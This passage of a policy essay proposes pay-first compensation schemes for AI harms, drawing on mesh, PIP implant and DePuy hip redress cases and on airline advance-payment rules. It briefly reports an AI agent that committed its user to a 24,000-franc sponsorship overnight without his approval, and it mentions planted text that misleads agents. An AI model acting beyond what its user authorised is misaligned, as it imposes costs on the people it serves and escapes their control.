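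Hughes wanted fixed payments first because individual assessment needs more evidence and takes longer to set up. To get the fixed sum, a woman would have to show that she had received mesh between certain dates and had a "qualifying injury", which experts would define broadly. She wouldn't have to prove that her surgeon was careless or the mesh defective, and her account would be presumed true. If she then applied to the main scheme, she wouldn't have to prove the same facts again. The first payment would be a minimum, like the flat sum for Dutch parents.

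Hughes did not recommend an amount for the interim payment, but the median suggested by patients who answered her survey was £25,000. She thought 10,000 might be a low estimate of the number of people harmed by mesh, and could not give a high one. At £25,000 each, 10,000 payments would cost £250 million. Her central estimate was that about 14,000 children in England were exposed to valproate in the womb between 1973 and 2017. If all of them qualified too, the total would be £600 million.

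Without an upper estimate, the proposal is harder for a government to accept, because ministers would have to commit to paying before they knew how many people had been harmed. Hughes expected applications to the interim scheme to show that number. Ministers could reduce the uncertainty by opening a register of claimants first. Hughes also left open whether the government, the manufacturers or both should pay. If ministers try to settle that with the manufacturers before paying anyone, patients will have to wait until the dispute is over.

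The government has still not decided. In March 2026 the health secretary promised progress on a decision "within this Parliament" (Patient Safety Commissioner, *Secretary of State and Social Care reaffirms commitment to respond*, 2026). This Parliament can last until 2029. Hughes used her legal powers in June to demand information by mid-July. That month there was still no valproate scheme and no date for a full response (Marshall, *'Stark lack of government response' on valproate redress, patient safety commissioner says*, 2026). In November the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish health ministers also pressed the UK government to explain its plans (Bone, *Devolved governments call for action on valproate redress*, 2026).

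The government replied to Hughes on 2 December 2026. The Patient Safety Commissioner said in *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026) that the reply left thousands of people with "no decision, no firm timetable and no clear route to redress". By then, almost six and a half years had passed since the apology and 28 years since mesh went on sale.

Women can sue in the meantime, and some have won damages or settled, mostly by showing that their medical care was negligent. The NHS body that handles claims set up web pages to help mesh and valproate patients start a claim, but by April 2023 it had received only 16 new claims this way and had paid none of them. The pages did not change the law, including the time limits, which are a particular problem when a patient doesn't realise for years that her implant is making her ill.

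Group lawsuits have worked better elsewhere, though not quickly or cheaply. Hundreds of Scottish women reportedly settled with the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson in 2020 for an undisclosed sum. Australian women won a group case in 2019 after a seven-month trial with 48 witnesses and more than 5,000 documents. The appeal lasted until 2021.

### PIP breast implants and the certifier

In March 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with a cheap, unapproved silicone gel. The implants ruptured unusually often. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) notes that the French health ministry advised all the women affected to have them removed as a precaution. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that PIP sold almost a million implants between 2001 and 2010 to an estimated 400,000 women, most of them in Latin America.

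PIP went into liquidation after the scandal broke, so its victims sought compensation from others, including its insurer, Allianz. Allianz argued that PIP had deceived it and asked a court in Toulon to cancel the policies. The court refused, and other French courts ordered Allianz to compensate victims, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. But the policy covered only women who had their operations in France. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law's ban on discrimination by nationality did not override that restriction.

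Thousands of women instead sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP for the European market. It had inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and 2010 without noticing the fraud. TÜV Rheinland says in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it certified PIP's quality management and never tested the implants, and that PIP systematically hid the evidence. Companies that verify AI systems could make the same defence if their job is to check a developer's procedures and the developer lies to them.

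Courts in different countries disagreed about this defence. German courts rejected the claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed lawsuits. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must act on evidence that a device may not meet the rules. French courts eventually found that TÜV should have done more. The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence reasoned that a check of PIP's purchases would have shown it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

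### What happened to the provisional payments

In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay about 1,700 women a provisional sum while experts assessed each case. A French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale gives the sum as 3,000 euros each, while Le Quotidien du Médecin gives 3,400. TÜV appealed, but the appeal court refused to suspend the order during the appeal, so the company paid the women 5.8 million euros. The first payments came nearly four years after the fraud was discovered.

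In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided that TÜV had done nothing wrong, so the women technically owed the money back. By then experts had completed more than 100 individual assessments, which the women's lawyer said would be wasted. TÜV had not decided whether to demand repayment. In October 2018 France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling and sent the case back for another hearing (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018). The women had gone more than three years without knowing whether they would have to repay the money.

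Meanwhile, in January 2017, the Toulon court had ordered TÜV to pay another 20,000 women 3,000 euros each, or 60 million euros (DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017)). The Aix court found TÜV liable in February 2021. Two years later, almost 13 years after the discovery, it awarded 13 women between 7,000 and more than 37,000 euros, an average of 16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The provisional 3,000 euros that some women had already received was less than a fifth of that average.

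Most of the others lacked even that certainty. In May 2023 France's highest court confirmed that TÜV was liable, but it also overturned parts of several appeal rulings and sent those cases to a different court, in Lyon. One of the overturned rulings had limited TÜV's liability to the period after September 2006, which excluded hundreds of women. TÜV's lawyer said that thousands of individual assessments were still in progress. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the Lyon judgments could also be appealed. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that the highest court held again in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

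The provisional payments gave many women some money years before a final award, but they were too small to replace it and depended on a disputed finding of fault. A rule like the one for ONIAM, where patients keep the money even if a judge later clears the doctor, would have removed the women's fear of having to repay the money. But under such a rule, TÜV could not have recovered the 5.8 million euros even if it had won, and courts might have become more reluctant to order early payments.

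### A manufacturer that paid early

In August 2010 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR artificial hips after British registry data showed that too many patients needed a second operation to replace them. It offered to pay for patients' tests and treatment without waiting for a lawsuit. DePuy's *ASR™ Hazard Alert Reference Guide for Healthcare Professionals* (2010), which it wrote for Australia and New Zealand, sets out the terms:

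| Term | What DePuy offered |
|---|---|
| Costs covered | Reasonable costs of scans, blood tests and replacement surgery, plus expenses such as travel |
| Time limits | Surgery within seven years of the original operation, tests within five years of the recall |
| Possible exclusions | Infection, injury without a tissue reaction, some early fractures, the wrong size of implant |
| What patients handed over | Medical records, X-rays and the removed hip, if they consented |
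| Right to sue | Kept in full |

The offer did not require proof that the hip was defective, but DePuy could still dispute causation, for example by blaming an infection. The seven-year limit also excluded hips that failed later. Someone who received a hip in January 2006 and needed a new one in March 2013 would have missed the limit by about two months.

Patients kept their right to sue, but giving the company their records and the removed hip could weaken a future lawsuit. Refusing to share medical information made payment unlikely. In Britain, patients could refuse to release the hip by deleting that part of the form, according to the *DePuy ASR group action FAQs* from Leigh Day, a law firm that represented them. To be compensated for pain, they still had to prove that a defect, rather than an infection or the surgeon's technique, had made the hip fail.

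The company that handled American claims also had its own doctors decide whether DePuy would pay for an operation. Fox Business' *DePuy's handling of hip recall sparks questions* reports that manufacturers usually accept the recommendation of the patient's doctor. A refusal could rule out surgery for anyone who couldn't afford it. Even when a claim was approved, the money did not always come in time to pay for surgery. A teacher in Hawaii needed a double hip replacement costing $43,467, and his health insurer would not pay. The claims company offered to reimburse him only after he had paid the bill himself, according to CBS News. His insurer later agreed to pay.

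DePuy has not published how long patients waited for these payments. About a month after the recall, it was still finalising the process in New Zealand, though it planned to approve costs in advance and pay some hospitals directly. DePuy (2013) said the programme had made "thousands of payments" worldwide by November 2013. In Australia, the company had paid more than $21 million and was dealing with about 3,500 claims when Mondaq published its account. An Australian Senate committee heard from patients and concluded that the company "did not serve patients well" (Parliament of Australia).

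Fuller compensation came sooner than in the PIP case. In November 2013, a little over three years after the recall, DePuy agreed to pay American patients about $2.5 billion. It expected about 8,000 to take part, an average of roughly $312,500 each, and planned to make most payments in 2014. Patients qualified if they had replacement surgery by 31 August 2013 for reasons related to the recall. Those who had the operation later could at first use only the reimbursement programme.

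### Why the hip patients waited less

| Case | Problem became public | First payments | Fuller compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh, England | By February 2018, when the government announced a review | None from a government scheme by December 2026 | Individual lawsuits only |
| PIP implants, French lawsuits against TÜV | March 2010 | About 3,000 euros each, after the November 2013 order | 13 women awarded an average of 16,555 euros in February 2023, many others still waiting that May |
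| ASR hips, United States | August 2010 | Treatment costs, on unpublished dates | Settlement in November 2013, most payments due in 2014 |

DePuy's wealthy parent company and PIP's insolvency probably explain more of the difference than DePuy's decision to pay treatment costs early. Hip patients also had better evidence, because joint registries record who receives each type of implant and who later needs it replaced. Australia's registry had confirmed a high failure rate for the ASR hip by 2007, three years before the worldwide recall. Patients still had to show why their own hip had failed, but they could use registry data to help show that the product had a problem. England had no comparable record for mesh. The NHS began developing a wider device registry in 2022, and problems with the data delayed its study of earlier pelvic surgery.

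The settlement's test, replacement surgery, was also simple to apply, because hospital records show whether and when the surgery took place. Mesh complications vary much more, which is one reason Hughes left experts to define a qualifying injury.

Like the four AI lawsuits, these three cases are too few and too prominent to show how long people usually wait. Counting from the date a problem became public also leaves out the time people waited before then. A woman who received mesh in 1999 and became ill in 2001 had already waited 17 years when the review began. None of the three cases has a published average time to first payment, so they are much weaker evidence of how quickly people are paid than the Australian motor figures.

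They are better evidence of the harm caused by having no scheme ready. When the problems emerged, no law required anyone to pay these patients while responsibility was in dispute. Most patients had to wait while officials, companies and courts worked out who qualified, who would pay and how much.

### Sweden's standing scheme

Sweden's Patient Injury Act of 1996 requires health care providers to carry insurance that compensates injured patients without proof of fault. The insurer must pay if a defect in a medical device, or incorrect handling of it, more likely than not caused the injury. A patient whose infusion pump delivers too much of a drug therefore doesn't need to find out whether the pump failed or a nurse set it wrongly. The insurer can pay and then pursue the manufacturer under product liability law.

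This rule would suit many injuries involving AI in hospitals, because developers and hospitals are likely to blame each other in the same way. But the patient still has to establish causation, and the device rule applies only if there was a defect or a handling mistake. The Act also covers injuries that different treatment could have avoided, but patients who suffer a known complication of a device with no defect, possibly including some mesh patients, may get nothing.

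People generally have to claim within ten years of the event that caused the injury, which could exclude harm that appears later. The EU's new Product Liability Directive allows up to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear.

Sweden's scheme also did not keep every implant case out of court. More than 200 women living in Sweden joined the French litigation against TÜV. An appeal court in Versailles rejected their claims, but in May 2023, 13 years after the fraud came to light, France's highest court sent the claims to Lyon to be heard again.

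## Which AI harms could a pay-first scheme cover, and how would it be set up?

Most patients with faulty implants had to wait because no scheme existed when the harm came to light. A legislature could set up a pay-first scheme for AI injuries in advance, but Tran lists timely redress among the questions that research on AI harm has neglected. Each kind of harm would need its own first payer and its own trigger, a simple fact that obliges the payer to pay something before responsibility is settled. A good trigger is quick to check and shows that the AI system probably caused the harm.

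| Harm | Usual main dispute | Possible first payer | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury by a robot or vehicle | Which company must pay | The operator's compulsory insurer | Evidence of contact, or of a sudden manoeuvre just before the injury |
| Medical error involving AI | Whether better care would have changed the outcome | The hospital's insurer | An independent doctor finds the missed condition in the original scan or records |
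| Loss from an AI agent's action or intrusion | Whether the user authorised the action | The company that runs the agent | A log shows an action outside the user's permissions |
| AI-assisted fraud | Which firm must bear the loss | The victim's bank | A payment record and a prompt report |
| Self-harm after chatbot use | Whether the chatbot caused the harm at all | A fund that chatbot developers pay for | Replies that encouraged self-harm, for a small payment only |

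### Robots and vehicles

Self-driving vehicles should soon routinely record the evidence needed to trigger a payment. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which require vehicles to store safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A legislature would have to impose a similar duty on the makers of pavement robots.

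The trigger fails most easily when the robot doesn't touch anyone. If the cyclist brakes to avoid the robot and skids on the wet tram rail, the robot's log may show only a smooth stop. Paying everyone who falls within a metre of a robot would cover the cyclist, but also people who fell for other reasons. It would be better to accept evidence from a witness or a street camera.

### Medical errors

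A hospital's insurer can pay a patient without deciding whether the doctor or the software made the mistake, as in Sweden. Working out what difference the mistake made is harder. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a certain cancer survive if doctors find it in January, but only 60 survive if an AI tool misses it and doctors find it in October. Of the 40 who die after a late diagnosis, 20 would have died anyway, and nobody can tell which 20. An independent doctor can confirm within days that the January scan showed a tumour, but not that the delay killed a particular patient. The insurer could pay early for the extra treatment that the delay made necessary and decide the claim for the death later.

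Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* proposes a no-fault scheme for medical AI injuries, modelled on the American vaccine-injury programme, which it calls successful. But that programme is slow, and its table of presumed injuries would be hard to adapt to missed diagnoses, because the patient was already ill.

The software's log may also leave out whether anyone checked its output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, while current logs typically record inputs, outputs and errors. A log could show that the tool marked a scan as clear, but not whether the radiologist examined the scan independently. This gap matters mainly when the hospital's insurer tries to recover money from the developer.

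### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking travel or sending messages. Yao describes a man who asked one to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay for it, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

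Yao suggests that courts ask four questions about an agent's log:

- Did the user set a goal?
- Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful action?
- Was the action within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making a large payment, without asking for confirmation?

The questions about permissions and confirmation suit a payment trigger, because a claims handler can answer them without working out what the user meant. The Davos agent's goal was open to interpretation, but a handler should be able to tell from its log whether anyone approved the sponsorship.

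This trigger fails if the user has given the agent permission to do everything, or if the agent runs on the user's own computer, where perhaps no company holds a full log. Dishonest users could have an agent send money to a friend and then claim a refund, so the early payment would need a cap.

Intrusions are harder to cover because the victim has no contract with whoever runs the agent. A clinic may learn from its server records that patient files were copied, but not whose agent copied them. The clinic's cyber insurance could pay first, and a guarantor fund could pay the patients, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays victims of untraced drivers.

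### AI-assisted fraud

Bank refunds already come close to a pay-first scheme for fraud, and they work partly because victims don't have to show that AI was involved. Otherwise, a parent tricked into sending money by a voice that sounded like their daughter's would need an expert to prove that software had cloned it, even though the loss is the same either way.

Leung and colleagues found that an insurance policy extension for deepfakes may pay the costs of responding to a fake video of an executive, but whether the stolen money is covered still depends on the wording of a crime policy. The bank trigger still fails for cash, many cryptocurrency payments and transfers abroad.

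### Why self-harm after chatbot use is hardest

After a suicide, the family may have a transcript of the person's chatbot conversations, but the main dispute is whether those conversations led to the death. A scheme can't pay on the basis of chatbot use alone, because so many people use chatbots. Suppose 10,000 people in a country would die by suicide each year even without chatbots, and 3,000 of them used one in their last month. If chatbots caused another 60 deaths, a scheme that paid whenever the person had used one would pay 3,060 families, only about 2% of whom would have lost someone because of a chatbot.

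The chatbot's replies make a better test. A scheme could require proof that they encouraged self-harm, or that the company's software had flagged the user as in danger and nobody followed the company's procedure. These facts suggest the company did something wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the death. People may use a chatbot more as their condition gets worse, so some of the most alarming transcripts will come from people who were already at the highest risk.

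Yao would hold the developer strictly liable if nothing in the log connects the user's own aims to the self-harm content. That would settle who was responsible for the content, but not whether the content changed what the user did. A transcript can also contain evidence for both sides. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* mentions a suit over a man's suicide in which Google replied that its chatbot had directed him to crisis support.

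A fund could still pay a small fixed sum for funeral costs and counselling if the transcript met the test. The family would not have to return the money and could pursue the larger claim separately.

### Should anyone pay on partial evidence?

A company that holds the logs has an advantage if claimants must prove everything before they receive any money, and a simple trigger for payment removes that advantage. An insurer can also absorb a mistake more easily than an injured person can.

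But if a scheme pays on partial evidence, some companies will pay for harm they didn't cause. If certain log entries trigger payment, companies also have a reason to record less. To avoid payments, chatbot developers might end every conversation with a distressed person, including conversations that were helping. Payments can also mislead the public. If a fund paid 300 families, people might conclude that chatbots had caused 300 deaths, even though nobody had determined that.

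These objections are weak when a robot swerves into a cyclist and breaks their collarbone, because few payments in such cases would be mistakes. They are much stronger for chatbots. The size of the early payment should therefore depend on how strongly the trigger indicates that the AI system caused the harm. It should cover most of the urgent costs after a collision and be much smaller after a suicide linked to a chatbot.

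*Law Proofing the Future* argues that private insurance deals with unexpected AI injuries more efficiently than no-fault liability does. That is a good reason to let health insurers keep paying hospital bills, but doing so doesn't fill the gaps in their cover.

### What records could support a trigger?

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The processor's memory may change within a single request. The full text given to the model, including any documents the system retrieved, is usually lost unless someone logged it. The trained model and its training data last longest, but the developer usually holds them. So the people first affected by an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it.

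Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own logs, and the developer can examine the model. A regulator sees only the inputs and outputs, and later learns that the developer has updated the model. They want companies to be able to prove which model version, settings and retrieved documents produced a particular output.

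A payment trigger requires much less than a full explanation. For an agent, the trigger could rely on a record of what the agent did, when, under which permissions and with whose approval. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep complete inputs and outputs by default, along with times and version details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing the whole sequence of steps that led to an incident, partly because text planted to mislead an agent may exist only briefly. An agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

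Companies may delete these records before a claimant asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Under the 30-day default, a family that takes three months to find a lawyer could be too late to get the records. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

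The EU's AI Act will require longer storage for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of an online guide to the Act, says these systems must be able to record events automatically. The Commission's *Article 26* says businesses that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. Even so, logs kept for only six months could be deleted long before a three-year deadline to sue.

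These duties haven't started yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports.

Keeping every log for years would put privacy at risk, because chatbot logs contain very private conversations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation. A pay-first law could require companies to keep the relevant logs longer as soon as the system detects an accident or someone gives notice of a claim.

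### The parts of a workable rule

Airlines already have to pay before anyone settles who was responsible for an accident. The British version of *Regulation (EC) No 2027/97 on air carrier liability* (1997) requires an airline to make a payment when a passenger is killed or injured. The airline must pay within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to compensation, and the amount must meet their immediate economic needs. For a death, the minimum is 16,000 special drawing rights (an international currency unit), or more than $20,000.

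The payment is not an admission of liability, and the airline can deduct it from later compensation. *Air carrier passenger and baggage liability*, EUR-Lex's summary of the EU version, says the recipient keeps the money unless the airline paid someone who wasn't entitled to it or proves that the claimant's own negligence contributed to the harm.

This works partly because everyone knows which airline was flying the plane and who was on board. A scheme for robots would need a register that connects each robot to an insurer. The airline article also sets no penalty for paying late, which an AI scheme should add. For the cyclist's injury, the rule could look like this:

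| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A medical record of the injury, plus a log, video or witness showing contact or a sudden manoeuvre nearby |
| First payer | The robot operator's insurer, or a guarantor fund if there is none |
| Early fixed sum | 5,000 within 15 days, and another 5,000 in each of the next two months |
| Deadline penalty | An insurer that pays late owes 10% extra and can no longer dispute that instalment |
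| Preserved logs | The operator and its suppliers keep all relevant records from the moment they receive notice |
| Recovery right | The insurer can claim from any responsible company, but from the cyclist only for dishonesty |
| Appeal | An independent adjudicator decides within 30 days, and payments continue in the meantime |
| Published waiting times | Times to first and final payment, and the age of claims still open |

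The instalments total the 15,000 in bills due in the first three months. Paying in stages also limits how much an insurer can lose by mistake. If it discovers in the third week that the robot was on another street, it has lost only 5,000. The penalty applies to one instalment at a time, so an insurer that is late with one can still dispute the rest of the claim.

Yao argues that missing logs can justify shifting the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. Under this rule, the adjudicator could treat the trigger as met if the operator had deleted its logs. If a supplier had deleted the logs, the insurer would still pay the cyclist, but the supplier would have to prove it wasn't responsible when the insurer tried to recover the money.

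### How a queue builds up

Deadlines don't help much if the scheme has too few staff. Suppose it receives 1,200 claims a year and decides 800, in the order they arrive. In the fourth year, a faulty update injures another 2,000 people.

| End of year | Received that year | Decided that year | Waiting | Wait for a new claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 | 12 months |
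| 3 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 | 18 months |
| 4, without the surge | 1,200 | 800 | 1,600 | 24 months |
| 4, with the surge | 3,200 | 800 | 3,600 | 54 months |

The scheme's statistics would understate the wait for new applicants. Claims decided in the third year would have taken an average of 10 months, while someone who applied at the end of that year would wait 18 months. The scheme should therefore publish the age of open claims as well as the average wait for decided ones.

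Hiring more people after the surge would help only gradually. If the scheme doubled its capacity to 1,600 decisions a year at the end of year four, a new claimant would still wait 27 months. With 1,200 new claims arriving each year, the scheme would need nine years to clear the backlog.

The scheme could save more time by investigating the faulty update once for all 2,000 people. If each of their claims then took a quarter of the usual work, the wait at the end of year four would be about 32 months, even without new staff. But everyone injured by the update would have to wait for the shared investigation to finish, as families did in the American autism cases.

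Early payments can be made without waiting in the queue for final decisions. If checking whether a claim meets the trigger takes a twentieth of the work of a full decision, checking 1,200 claims takes as much work as 60 decisions. The scheme would then decide 740 claims a year instead of 800, and after three years a new claimant would wait about 22 months for a final decision instead of 18. But people who met the trigger could receive their first payment within weeks. The surge would bring the year's total to 3,200 checks, which would take as much work as 160 decisions, and the existing staff could still manage that.

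### Should early payment end the right to sue?

If accepting the early 15,000 ended the cyclist's claim, the insurer would avoid a lawsuit and might pay more willingly. But a cyclist with urgent bills might accept and give up a claim worth 42,000 on average. Careful claimants would want legal advice before signing, which would delay the first payment. Claimants who accept early payments should therefore keep the right to sue, as airline passengers do, and the insurer should be able to deduct those payments from any later award.

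The choice is harder for a final award that covers the whole loss. If claimants could take the award and still sue for more, companies would face higher costs. Suppose the scheme pays 1,000 people and 100 of them then sue, at 30,000 each in legal fees. That adds 3 million, or 3,000 per person paid. Ending the right to sue would save this money and let insurers close their files sooner.

It would also weaken accountability, because a fund may pay claimants without making the company produce documents or answer questions, as a lawsuit can. Sie argues that injury law exists to let victims hold wrongdoers to account, but still supports a no-fault scheme because patients who can't show that anyone breached a duty have no claim under injury law anyway. This reasoning overlooks patients who could have proved a breach if they had seen the logs. Claimants should therefore receive the relevant logs,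 and perhaps 90 days to consider them, before they choose between a final award and a lawsuit.

Many victims would probably choose the award, because winning in court doesn't guarantee full payment. Nguyen and colleagues describe a victim who loses $100,000 in a place where each defendant owes only its own share. If one defendant is 20% at fault and the other is 80% at fault but has no money, the victim receives $20,000. A scheme that paid the full loss would take over the risk that a defendant can't pay.

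If a family blames a chatbot for a death, the scheme would pay only for the funeral and counselling. The family should keep the right to sue for the rest of their compensation, because a court may be the only body that examines whether the chatbot caused the death.
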